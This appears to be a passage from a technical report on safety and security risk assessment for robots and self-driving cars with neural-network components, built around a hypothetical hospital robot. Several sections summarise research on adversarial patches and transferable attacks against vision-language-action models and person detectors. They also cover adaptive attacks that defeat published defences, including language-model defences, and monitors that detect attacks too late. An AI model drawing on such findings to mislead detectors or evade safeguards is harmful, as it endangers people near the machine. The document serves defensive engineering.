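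They ran an ordinary HAZOP on the cart's data flows, with security experts taking part and malicious acts included among the possible causes. They assumed a highly capable attacker, because anyone could buy such a vehicle and practise attacking it. One row covers the case where no image arrives from the camera. The causes are a hardware failure or someone tampering with the lens, and the hazard is that the cart makes an unnecessary emergency stop. For this case, they recommended checking that the camera feed is alive and checking image quality.

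The second check would also catch the hospital robot's dirty lens, whether or not anyone dirtied it on purpose. This is the best argument for a shared HAZOP. But the project carried out only the preliminary analysis, the fourth of seven steps in its risk-assessment process. It described but did not carry out the later steps, which develop specific attacks and rank them by the skill they require.

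In April 2026, Pavlitska and colleagues published a workflow that combines HARA and TARA for neural networks used for perception in self-driving cars. Both analyses start from the same system definition and then run in parallel. HARA identifies functions and hazards, assigns ratings, and ends with safety goals, while TARA identifies assets and threats, assigns ratings, and ends with decisions about security risks.

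The workflow examines five limitations of neural networks:

- They cope badly with situations unlike their training.
- They need a lot of computing power.
- Engineers can't easily explain their decisions.
- They can report impossible things, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air.
- Small changes to the input can mislead them.

Analysing each limitation separately shows where safety and security overlap. Poor performance in unfamiliar situations appears in the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) as a failure to detect an object, and in the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) as an attack in which someone deliberately puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car. The same limitation can also be more serious in one analysis than in the other. Impossible outputs, for example, have a fairly low safety impact but are a greater security concern because an attacker could try to cause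 them.

Pavlitska and colleagues assigned all the ratings themselves, which they say makes the ratings subjective. The scope is a more serious problem for a robot maker, because they identify six assets but drop three that the limitations don't directly affect, including the one that covers model updates and the training pipeline. The analysis still includes poisoned training images as a threat to the network's behaviour, but it doesn't cover an intruder who replaces the whole model during an update. A team that adopts this workflow should keep its full asset inventory.

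Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, combine HARA with STPA. They identify hazards and possible losses and link them to unsafe commands. Then they build a state machine, a model of the stages a car passes through, such as "hazard detected", "collision imminent" and "manoeuvre failed". They generate test scenarios from this model, run them and measure their coverage.

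In their example, a truck blocks a T-junction and the car has to brake or swerve. They ran 1,880 simulations with different speeds, road grip and times to collision. In the main set, swerving avoided a collision in 81% of cases, compared with 45% for braking alone. Because these figures compare manoeuvres, they don't show whether one method of analysis is better than another.

The paper reports that the combined approach covers 100% of hazards and unsafe commands, while traditional HARA covers at most 75% of hazards and traditional STPA covers at most 19% of unsafe commands. But the combined approach reaches 100% "by construction", since its scenarios come from the same lists used to measure coverage. It would still score 100% if those lists were missing something important.

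The simulations also assume that the car's sensors detect the objects around it, so they couldn't show how often the car fails to detect a pedestrian properly, which is one of the listed hazards. The most useful idea for the hospital robot's maker is the fine grid of simulations. The boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions was off by up to half a second with 25 simulations, but was clear with 1,165. If the maker simulated the robot at many speeds and distances, the late braking would show up as a region of collisions.

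### One joint analysis or several

Like a shared table, a joint analysis is useful mainly because it reveals conflicts between safety and security. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a safety case is incomplete and unconvincing if it leaves out security. For their golf cart, for example, a safety engineer might treat an emergency stop as the safe outcome, but an attacker who could trigger one in the middle of a traffic junction could cause a crash. Czekster (2025), in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues*, goes further and proposes combining security, safety and privacy in one risk assessment.

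But the two kinds of analysis become outdated at different rates. Czekster also warns that a threat model may be out of date by the time someone finishes updating it, but the hospital robot's stopping distance stays the same until the maker changes the robot or the floor. If one analysis covered both, the team could have to revisit safety work that is still valid after each new attack or, more likely, would put off the update because it was too much trouble.

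The work also requires different skills. Someone who knows how to break into a fleet server may not know how quickly a frail patient can step aside. Having security and safety specialists meet to discuss every row would waste much of their time, and a small company may not be able to hold such meetings.

It is usually better to keep the analyses separate, have them exchange results, and combine those results in the TCV table. The safety and security teams need to exchange information at three points. First, both teams should use the same description of the robot and the same list of ways it can hurt people, so that each accident in the HARA also becomes a damage scenario in the TARA. Second, when the security team finds an attack that could change a safety setting, such as the 1.2-metre threshold, the safety team adds the attack as a cause. Third, both teams review the controls together before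 anyone builds them, to catch conflicts like the one over the stop button.

A company with only three or four engineers could reasonably do the whole analysis in one room. A security-informed HAZOP like the one in TIGARS suits such a team because it needs little more than a diagram, a list of guide words and someone who thinks like an attacker.

### Which method to use first

The choice depends on what the team most needs to know.

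| Question | Method to use first |
|---|---|
| What could someone tamper with, and which suppliers does the robot depend on? | TCV table, then a TARA for the most serious rows |
| Could the robot hurt someone when every part works as designed? | STPA |
| Does the detector work for everyone who uses the corridor? | The tests in ISO 21448 |
| What happens if a particular part breaks? | FMEA |
| How likely is one particular accident? | Fault tree |
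| How rigorously must engineers develop a safeguard? | HARA |
| What could go wrong with a design that is still a sketch? | HAZOP |

If the hospital robot's team has time for only one addition to its TCV table, it should probably apply STPA to the few commands that start, steer or stop the robot. That would cover the table's weakest point, and it should take days rather than months because there are so few commands. The wheelchair tests should come next, because the team already suspects a problem with the detector and needs to find out how bad it is.

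## Limits of the method for learned components

Filling in a row of a TCV table means assuming that the weakness has a specific location, that someone can estimate how often an attack on it succeeds, and that the row is independent of the others. It also means assuming that the control works as well as it did in testing and that the asset will not change over the next month. These assumptions are reasonable for the hospital robot's radio, but all of them are doubtful for its person detector.

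Much of the recent evidence comes from robot arms run by vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The hospital robot has a separate detector and planner, so the numbers from those arms don't apply to it. But its detector is also a neural network trained on images, so it probably has similar weaknesses.

### Errors that nobody can list

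An engineer can identify the radio's missing check, add it and test it. The missing wheelchair pictures are one gap that somebody happened to notice in a network that could fail on any of a practically endless number of images. In the table, the two look like the same kind of entry.

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested six published robot models in simulation, first under normal conditions and then with various changes. The table shows the success rates of the three models whose results Wang and colleagues consider strictly comparable. "Changed robot" means a change to the robot's appearance or build.

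| Model | Normal conditions | Changed camera view | Changed robot | Changed lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 70.6% | 75.1% | 96.8% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 94.9% |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 44.7% | 72.0% | 94.2% |

GR00T-N1.7 has the best score under normal conditions and by far the worst with a changed robot. "Sensitive to camera position" would be a good vulnerability entry for FastWAM, but for GR00T-N1.7 it would miss the bigger problem of sensitivity to changes in the robot. The test also covers only the kinds of change that its designers listed, so it could miss other vulnerabilities.

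A learned component's weaknesses also depend on the task. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes tests on a real robot with cameras in positions that it hadn't trained on. With a better training method, the robot succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid, but in only 14 of 30 at a task with a headphone stand. Before that training, it had succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts at the headphone stand task.

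Models are improving. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which introduced the tests that Wang and colleagues used, the older model OpenVLA succeeded less than 1% of the time when the camera view was changed. But the team can't tell from a better average where the remaining failures are.

### How much a clean test proves

If the team can't list the errors, it can at least try to measure how often they happen. Suppose the detector finds the person in every one of n independent trials. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

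(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the bound as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50.

A hospital would want a much lower miss rate. Suppose a maker has 100 robots and each passes 500 people a day. At a miss rate of one in a million, the fleet would still miss someone about every 20 days. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the maker needs about three million trials without a miss. At one trial a minute, day and night, that takes nearly six years. One miss raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

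*CORE-RL* (2026) uses an exact version of this bound that allows for failures. It counts a robot policy as ready to use only if the upper bound on the failure rate, not just the observed rate, is below the chosen limit. The same rule would work well for the table's V column, since 20 runs with no misses still leave an upper bound of 14% on the miss rate.

The maker could run millions of trials in simulation, but the bound would then apply only to the simulated corridor. Even in a real corridor, the bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble later use. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials often share a set-up or an operator. Three thousand passes by the same dummy in the same wheelchair give an amount of evidence much closer to that from one independent trial than from three thousand.

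Operating conditions also change over time. In a simulation described in *M-WAM* (2026), raising the cameras by 5 cm cut the success rates of existing models by 39 to 57 percentage points. The paper's own model lost only 6.6 points, so this sensitivity isn't inevitable. But a technician could easily mount the hospital robot's camera on a slightly taller bracket without thinking of it as a change to the AI.

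The bound covers only scenes that occur by chance, so it does not apply to an attacker, who chooses the scene. The afternoon test with a dummy and a few printed patterns is still worth doing, but it shows only how well those patterns work, and a determined attacker may find a better one.

### One model behind many rows

The hospital robot's table has a row for the pattern that hides a person. It should also have rows for the patient's blanket and for the wheelchair pictures missing from the training data. The three problems have different causes, but they all involve the same neural network, which every other robot in the fleet also uses.

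Failures that come together change how bad the worst case is, but the total expected harm is still correct because averages add up whether or not failures are independent. Suppose each of 40 robots has a 1% chance a year of getting a faulty detector (again illustrative). The expected number is 0.4 robots a year either way. If the faults are independent, the chance that ten or more robots have one in the same year is far below one in a billion. If all 40 receive the same model, there is a 1% chance a year that all of them have a faulty detector.

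On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo self-driving taxis drove into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBT News. Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles for this one software problem, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety agency. A month earlier, it had recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might drive into standing water, according to another NHTSA letter.

Models from different companies can share weaknesses too. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, made a disruptive pattern using one published model and tested it on related models that other researchers had fine-tuned. In simulation, one related model's success rate fell from 98.25% to 5.75%. The rate for another group of related models fell less, from 97% to 43.5%. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, tested a similar attack on 12 models and made them fail 64%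 of the time on average.

The hospital robot's detector started as a public vision model. If an attacker can work from that model, the pattern attack loses the 7 feasibility points it got for needing confidential details. The total falls from 18 to 11, which raises the risk value from 3 to 4. Nobody has shown that an attack developed on the public model would work on the hospital's detector, but the team shouldn't count on secrecy until it has tested one.

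### Defences that attackers know about

A signature check does much the same thing whoever is trying to get past it. Many defences for learned components don't.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, studied nearly the same problem as the hospital robot's. They printed a pattern on a shirt and trousers, filmed two people turning in a circle while wearing them, and ran the images through a person detector. Without a defence, the detector missed the wearer in 96% of images. With each of nine published defences, it still missed the wearer in more than 64% of images.

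Earlier tests of these defences usually used a patch of a fixed size, and in some cases only added it to the images digitally. One defence raised the detector's score for finding people from 37% to at least 53% against a patch of the usual size, but made no significant difference against a patch one and a half times as large that was designed with the defence in mind.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that two of the nine defences stopped a printed patch in physical tests. A maker that had run only that test could have written "input filter" in the control column and lowered V, which would have been wrong given the results with the clothes. More worryingly, another defence in the same tests sometimes mistook people for patches and made the detector's results worse, so a filter like that would add a new hazard to a hospital robot.

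VLA models show the same gap between a fixed attack and one that adapts. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a model given extra training on examples of an attack. On long simulated tasks, the original model succeeded 10% of the time under attack and the retrained model 85.2%. When they made a new attack pattern for the retrained model, its success rate fell to 43.8%. A team that stopped after the first test would have recorded a failure rate of about 15%, but an attacker who adapted could raise it to about 56%.

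Training against one attack may not help with another. On an older model, the same kind of training gave a success rate of 60.4% against its intended attack and 2.8% against a different one. Another defence scored over 70% against both, so defences are worth comparing. In trials with a real arm and printed patterns, a defence learned on other tasks raised average success from 20.3% to 45.8%, but the arm still failed more often than not.

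Defences for language models like the robot's planner have also failed in later tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 of them, most with a success rate above 90%. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) observes that defences that last tend to rely on something the attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports on an attack detector that did well even when the attacker knew how it worked. Patterns that evaded it lost most of their effect. This is encouraging, but the people who designed the defence also chose the attacks used to test it.

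A monitor can also detect a pattern too late. In *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026), researchers removed a pattern partway through a simulated task, and the robot recovered in only 36.2% of cases, compared with 89.9% after a harmless disturbance that had pushed its movements off course by a similar amount. By the time the pattern was gone, the robot or the objects around it were in the wrong place. Even at 0.7 m/s, the hospital robot drives 1.4 metres in two seconds, so a monitor that takes that long to detect the pattern could be too late to protect a patient 1.2 metres away.

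### Every retraining makes a new asset

Waymo recalled its driving software in December 2025 because vehicles using it could pass stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that vehicles stopping or already stopped for a bus could set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covers versions released from 20 August 2025 up to the 5 November release, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. If so, a team that had analysed "the driving software" in July would have had a table that no longer matched the software's behaviour after the update, even though the asset's name had not changed.

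The fix was another update, and its effect is also in doubt. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that a school district in Austin counted 19 vehicles passing stopped buses, five of them after Waymo wrote to reassure the district about software updates. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said all its vehicles had the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

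The period since the fix is about four times as long as the period between the August release and the fix, so "most" doesn't prove that the fix did nothing. But if these incidents have the same cause, the fix didn't end the problem.

Retraining can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues added one of their defences to a model, its success rate without any attack fell from 97.2% to 93.0%, although a refined version avoided the loss. Small changes like this take many trials to detect. *Physical AI* calculates that even telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each version.

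A maker must also repeat the three million trials needed for the bound with each new version of a detector. If it released a version every month, it would have to run more than one trial a second.

### Narrowing the operating domain

One way to reduce these problems is to let the robot work only where the maker has tested it. If the hospital robot stays in one corridor with constant lighting, the tests can closely resemble its daily work, and fewer unexpected situations will arise.

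In June 2026, Waymo kept its vehicles off freeways while it worked on a fix for the closed-lane problem, as Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports. This control is very effective for as long as it lasts. By November, California was barring Waymo from state freeways after three vehicles had driven into construction zones near Burlingame, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo said that the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries. Days later it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

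A restriction on where a vehicle may operate is hard to enforce because the surroundings can change while the vehicle stays in the same place. Roadworks can make a permitted freeway forbidden overnight, and the vehicle has to detect this with the same software whose limits made the restriction necessary. For the hospital robot, a locked door or a magnetic strip on the floor would be a better boundary than anything the detector has to recognise, but neither would stop an attacker who is allowed into the corridor.

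### Bounding the learned part with a simpler monitor

A better response is to stop relying on the network for safety. In *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, Anderson and Dennis (2023) considered an imaginary robot that surveys a pond of nuclear waste. An image classifier helps it navigate, but they judged that nobody could yet make a safety claim about such a component. Instead, they surrounded the robot with whiskers and added a switch that cuts power to the propellers when a whisker touches something. The design is crude and the robot can't steer around the obstacle, but engineers can work out how often a switch fails.

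The hospital robot has to stop before contact because it might touch a patient. Its equivalent safeguard is the lidar brake, combined with the speed limit of 0.7 m/s. The maker then has to show only that the brake stops the robot within 1.2 metres of anything, rather than that the detector recognises everyone.

Testing the detector and the brake separately takes far fewer trials than testing them together. Suppose the detector misses fewer than one person in 100 and the brake fails fewer than once in 10,000 times. By the 3/n rule, the maker can support those claims with about 300 and 30,000 trials without a failure. If the failures are independent, both happen together less than once in a million times, a claim that would take about three million trials to support directly.

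The combined rate of one in a million holds only if the two fail independently. If a shared cause disables both once in 100,000 times, the rate rises to about 11 in a million. In the hospital robot, the shared onboard computer is an obvious candidate for such a cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes others, including frozen or late data and calibration errors that mislead the whole system while each sensor looks healthy.

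According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), engineers can often remove shared causes of hardware and software faults. But when sensors don't perform well enough, for example in fog, using different types of sensor reduces the overlap in their weaknesses without eliminating it.

Formal guarantees depend on similar conditions. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) analyses designs in which a verifiable safety layer checks a learned component. In the basic design, the guarantee holds only if the safety layer never produces a fault within the conditions engineers verified it for. A newer version lets the safety layer use information from the learned component, but the guarantee then holds only if that information is independent of the failure being guarded against. An attacker with a laser can deliberately break such an assumption, as the lidar spoofing tests showed.

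Even so, the monitor is the most convincing reply because it still helps when nobody anticipated the cause. But it only works for harms that a simple device can measure, so a lidar brake won't stop the planner from sending blood samples to the wrong ward.

### Assurance cases and AI safety standards

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. For the hospital robot, the top claim might be that it won't seriously injure anyone. A supporting claim would be that it stops in time whatever the detector outputs, and the brake tests would be the evidence for that.

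AMLAS is a University of York method for building such an argument for a learned component. It requires evidence at each stage, from safety requirements through data, training and testing to deployment. This would expose the wheelchair gap early, because someone would have to argue that the training pictures represent the people in the corridor.

According to Pavlitska and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, has the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning risks of the standards they compared. It recommends measures such as redundancy and robustness tests. They also describe ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on AI and functional safety that lists properties to examine for car cameras, including how well a model performs when conditions differ from those in its training. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn guidance into requirements. Pavlitska and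 colleagues conclude that the standards they compared still don't fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six regulatory and assurance bodies, including British regulators. Participants wanted an assurance case to state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and wanted tests to show that the AI and the safety system are independent. A TCV table usually doesn't include these assumptions or address whether the two systems are independent.

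But an assurance case only organises existing evidence. If the maker has 300 clean trials, the bound on the failure rate is 1% however well the argument is written. Anderson and Dennis left several parts of their example as placeholders because the documents didn't exist for an imaginary robot. A real maker could do the same and end up with an impressive diagram supported by very little evidence. Neither they nor the workshop measured whether robots with assurance cases hurt fewer people.

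### Rating classes of failure

The last reply is to rate whole classes of weakness instead of listing single ones. Pavlitska and colleagues do this with their five limitations of neural networks. For example, a row for "misses people in conditions unlike its training" still applies when someone discovers that the detector also struggles to detect people using crutches, which a row about wheelchairs wouldn't cover.

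The method is less precise for learned components. The tables list five threats under poor generalisation and poor robustness, and rate all five as high. These ratings are probably fair, but they don't help a company decide what to do next. They also hide differences that matter to patients, such as a high miss rate for wheelchair users.

The hospital's team would do best to use both the class and the known weaknesses. The class gets the row and the score, and the known weaknesses are listed under it as test cases, each with its own result. The score should be based on the worst result, not the average.

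### Which limits are special to the table

Switching to another method wouldn't solve most of these problems. The table below separates the problems that other hazard analyses share from those that the TCV table format adds.

| Limit | Other methods | Extra problem in a TCV table |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can list a network's errors | All face it, though ISO 21448 at least includes a search for unknown scenarios | A gap that nobody has named never gets a row |
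| Clean tests prove little about rare failures | Any method that uses a failure rate | V is one figure, with no space for the number of trials |
| A shared model fails in many places | FMEA also takes one failure at a time, but a fault tree can show a shared cause | Nothing links one row to another |
| Attackers adapt to defences | TARA and STPA-Sec | The control column doesn't record who tried to beat the control |
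| Retraining changes the asset | All | The inventory has a version number, but the scores don't |

The team can easily fix the problems in the last column by adding to each row the model version, the number of trials and the strongest attack tried, and by marking the rows that depend on the same network. The limits in the first column would remain in any format, which is a good reason to spend more of the budget on controls that don't depend on the detector, such as the speed limit.

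## What laws and standards require

Several laws require manufacturers to analyse what could go wrong with a machine, reduce the risks and keep a written record, though none requires a TCV table by name. This table shows the status of the main rules in December 2026.

| Rule | Machines | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Cars, vans, trucks and buses | In the EU, has covered all new vehicles since July 2024 |
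| EU Machinery Regulation | Robots and most other machines | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Connected products, but not type-approved vehicles | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Stand-alone uses, such as screening job applicants | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
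| AI requirements for machinery | Robots with high-risk AI | The Commission must add them to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |
| ISO 10218:2025 and IEC 62443 | Industrial robots and control systems | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to them |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, and many guides still give those dates.

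### Vehicles

UN Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to analyse cybersecurity risks before it can get type approval, the official permission to sell a model. The carmaker first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for how it manages cybersecurity. For each type of vehicle, it must then identify the critical elements and assess the risks to them, including risks from their interactions with one another and with outside systems. It must consider every threat in the regulation's annex, apply proportionate protections and test that they work.

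The carmaker gives the authority a formal set of documents and can keep the supporting detail itself. It must let inspectors see that detail and must keep it for at least ten years after production ends. Carmakers commonly do the analysis as a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) under ISO/SAE 21434, although the regulation doesn't require this. A table that covered only a car's AI would be too narrow for the regulation. The regulation covers attacks, so it would not apply to a detector that misses wheelchair users because it was poorly trained.

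The AI Act regulates vehicles only indirectly. Its first annex lists product laws in two sections. Makers of products covered by Section A must follow the Act's high-risk requirements. Vehicles fall under Section B, where almost none of the Act applies directly. Instead, the Act amends the EU's type-approval laws, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows in its full title. The Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new type-approval rules for AI safety components.

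Those rules have no deadline. A carmaker therefore has no direct duty under the AI Act's article on risk management, and won't have one in August 2028 unless type-approval law changes. ISO/PAS 8800, the guidance on AI in road vehicles, is voluntary.

### Robots under the Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006. The manufacturer must assess the machine's risks and design the machine to address them. The technical documentation must list the applicable safety requirements, the protective measures for each and, where appropriate, the remaining risks. The manufacturer must keep this documentation for at least ten years.

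Several of the requirements closely match problems in the hospital robot's table. One, quoted in IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, is that connecting another device must not lead to a hazardous situation, which covers the radio takeover. The control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. It must log the safety software versions that the maker uploads and keep each record for five years after the upload.

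The European Union regulation also helps with the earlier conflict over the stop button. It requires an emergency stop that people can reach quickly and that works in every operating mode, so the maker can't reserve it for staff with a paired device. The stop must not create new risks, so the maker has reason to consider what happens if the wheels lock in a doorway. It must also be a backup to other protections, so the maker can't rely on it to make up for late braking.

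Manufacturers' associations asked the Commission, in CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), to delay the regulation's cybersecurity requirements until the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin in December 2027. According to IBF Solutions, the associations put the cost of compliance at more than €1 million for each platform architecture. European trade unions opposed an earlier request for a delay, arguing that hazards from remote access were not new. In autumn 2026 the start date was still January 2027, according to *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business* from the Swedish research institute RISE, so a robot maker would be unwise to plan on a postponement.

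### When a robot's AI is high-risk

Before the Omnibus, a robot with high-risk AI would have had to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) complained in *Embodied AI* that the overlap created "confusing and tangled requirements". The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, alongside vehicles, but with a stronger commitment than vehicles have. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

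EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a French guide to the change, explains that the manufacturer will in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two. How much this simplifies the process depends on requirements that the Commission hasn't yet adopted. Until the machinery rules have their own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act, once those exist.

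The hospital robot's maker also has to work out whether its AI is high-risk. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The person detector is a safety component because its purpose is to make the robot slow down for people. The language-model planner has no such purpose, but it could still be a safety component if a bad plan could endanger someone.

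A safety component meets the AI Act's test, as adopted in 2024, only if the product must also be assessed by an outside body. According to the European Parliament, the Machinery Regulation makes this assessment compulsory for six categories, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The detector doesn't learn in use, but it changes whenever the maker retrains it. Industry groups told the Commission that the meaning of this category was unsettled, so the maker should ask an assessment body early whether the detector falls within it.

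The maker might also argue that the lidar brake and the fixed speed limit perform the safety function, and that the detector only makes the ride smoother. That argument works only if the robot is safe when the detector fails, so the law gives the maker another reason to rely on a simple monitor.

If the detector is high-risk, Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act are the best guide to what the machinery rules will contain. Article 9 requires a continuous process in which the provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, reduces them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance, which would make it hard to set the pass mark for detecting wheelchair users after seeing the results.

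Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the provider must deal with poisoned data, altered pre-trained models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Neither article sets an acceptable number of injuries, so the hospital and the maker have to choose their own limit.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers attacks on connected products, whether or not they contain AI. The manufacturer must write a cybersecurity risk assessment and a software bill of materials (SBOM) that covers at least the main software components. It must keep the assessment up to date for as long as it supports the product. Remote data processing counts as part of the product if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product would not work without it, so the fleet server probably belongs in the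 assessment.

These duties start on 11 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced non-binding advice that includes 67 practical examples and help with the risk assessment.

The reporting duties already apply, even to products sold before 2027. If an intruder replaces the person detector on the fleet server and this counts as a severe incident, the maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of finding out and a full notification within 72 hours. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a final report is due within a month. For an actively exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

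### Industrial robots

ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots in one part and complete installations, such as a robot arm with its fences and conveyors, in another. Both parts are based on a risk assessment. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. The standard doesn't cover the hospital robot, which isn't an industrial robot, but a maker of robot arms would have to combine safety and security in much the same way.

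IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control system security, includes the closest match to a TCV table. Its part on risk assessment requires the team to divide the system into zones (groups of assets with similar security needs) and conduits (the connections between zones). For each zone and conduit, the team records threats, vulnerabilities, consequences and likelihood, then the risk before and after countermeasures. The team also sets a target security level for each, from 1 for protection against casual or accidental misuse to 4 for protection against attackers with extensive resources.

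For the hospital robot, the fleet server would be one zone, the robot another, and the maintenance radio a conduit. The team would probably have found the missing radio sooner with this method than with the inventory, because they have to draw every connection that crosses a zone's boundary. The method doesn't treat learned components differently from other components, so it wouldn't reveal the wheelchair gap.

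### The AI Act's requirements as a list of risks

The AI Act requires providers to identify risks but doesn't list them in one place. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) extracted a list from Articles 9 to 15. They split the text into 111 candidate requirements and removed those that impose no duty on companies, which left 87. Four raters then sorted these into three kinds.

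| Kind of requirement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses an AI-specific risk | 27 | 31% |
| Requires a process | 40 | 46% |
| Requires a document | 20 | 23% |

All 18 requirements in Article 9, on risk management, are about process. A company could follow them and still have little idea which risks to look for. Of the 27 requirements that address AI risks, 11 are in the article on data and eight in the one on human oversight.

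The raters also named the risk behind each requirement. Two researchers merged the raters' labels into 40 risk sources, of which 17 are mostly about data, 13 are about how people interact with AI, and 10 are technical. The researchers used labels from 44 requirements, including some that only one rater had linked to an AI risk, so the list is more inclusive than the count of 27.

The raters agreed least about which requirements address AI risks, where they only just reached the study's threshold for substantial agreement. All four were AI engineers or researchers from the same institution. Their list is a sensible engineering reading of the Act, but a court or regulator may interpret the Act differently.

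A team can find the matching row for each of the 40 sources, or write down why none is needed. The illustrative table does this for five of the sources.

| Risk source | Article | Hospital robot's table |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficiently representative data | 10 | Has a row for the missing wheelchair pictures |
| Adversarial input | 15 | Has a row for the visual pattern |
| Model poisoning | 15 | No row, although the base vision model is in the inventory |
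| Self-reinforcing bias through feedback loops | 15 | No row, although camera clips go into the training pictures |
| Automation bias | 14 | No row for staff who trust the robot too much |

If the robot saves a clip only when the detector finds a person, it never saves clips of the wheelchair users whom the detector misses. This feedback loop will leave the next version with the same gap. The maker could fix this by also saving clips whenever the lidar detects something that the detector didn't report.

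The list has no specific entry for the radio takeover or the late braking, because neither is an AI problem. Schnitzer and colleagues add that the requirements don't explicitly address distribution shift, meaning conditions that differ from those in training. They call the list a minimum because Article 9 covers all foreseeable risks, so a table that matches all 40 entries could still omit the most important risk.

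### The United States

No general federal law in the United States requires this kind of analysis for ordinary robots or cars. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary.

On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, added foreign-made advanced robots to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models on the list can't get the authorisation that most electronic devices need before they can be imported or sold in the US. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes security agencies' fears that foreign actors could use the robots for surveillance or "remotely commandeer" them.

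The rule applies to autonomous mobile robots, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, so it would probably cover the hospital robot if its maker built it in Europe. The maker's nationality doesn't matter. A robot counts as foreign unless it meets the Buy American standard (LexBlog, 2026). The standard requires at least 65% of the cost of the robot's components to be domestic, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots* (2026).

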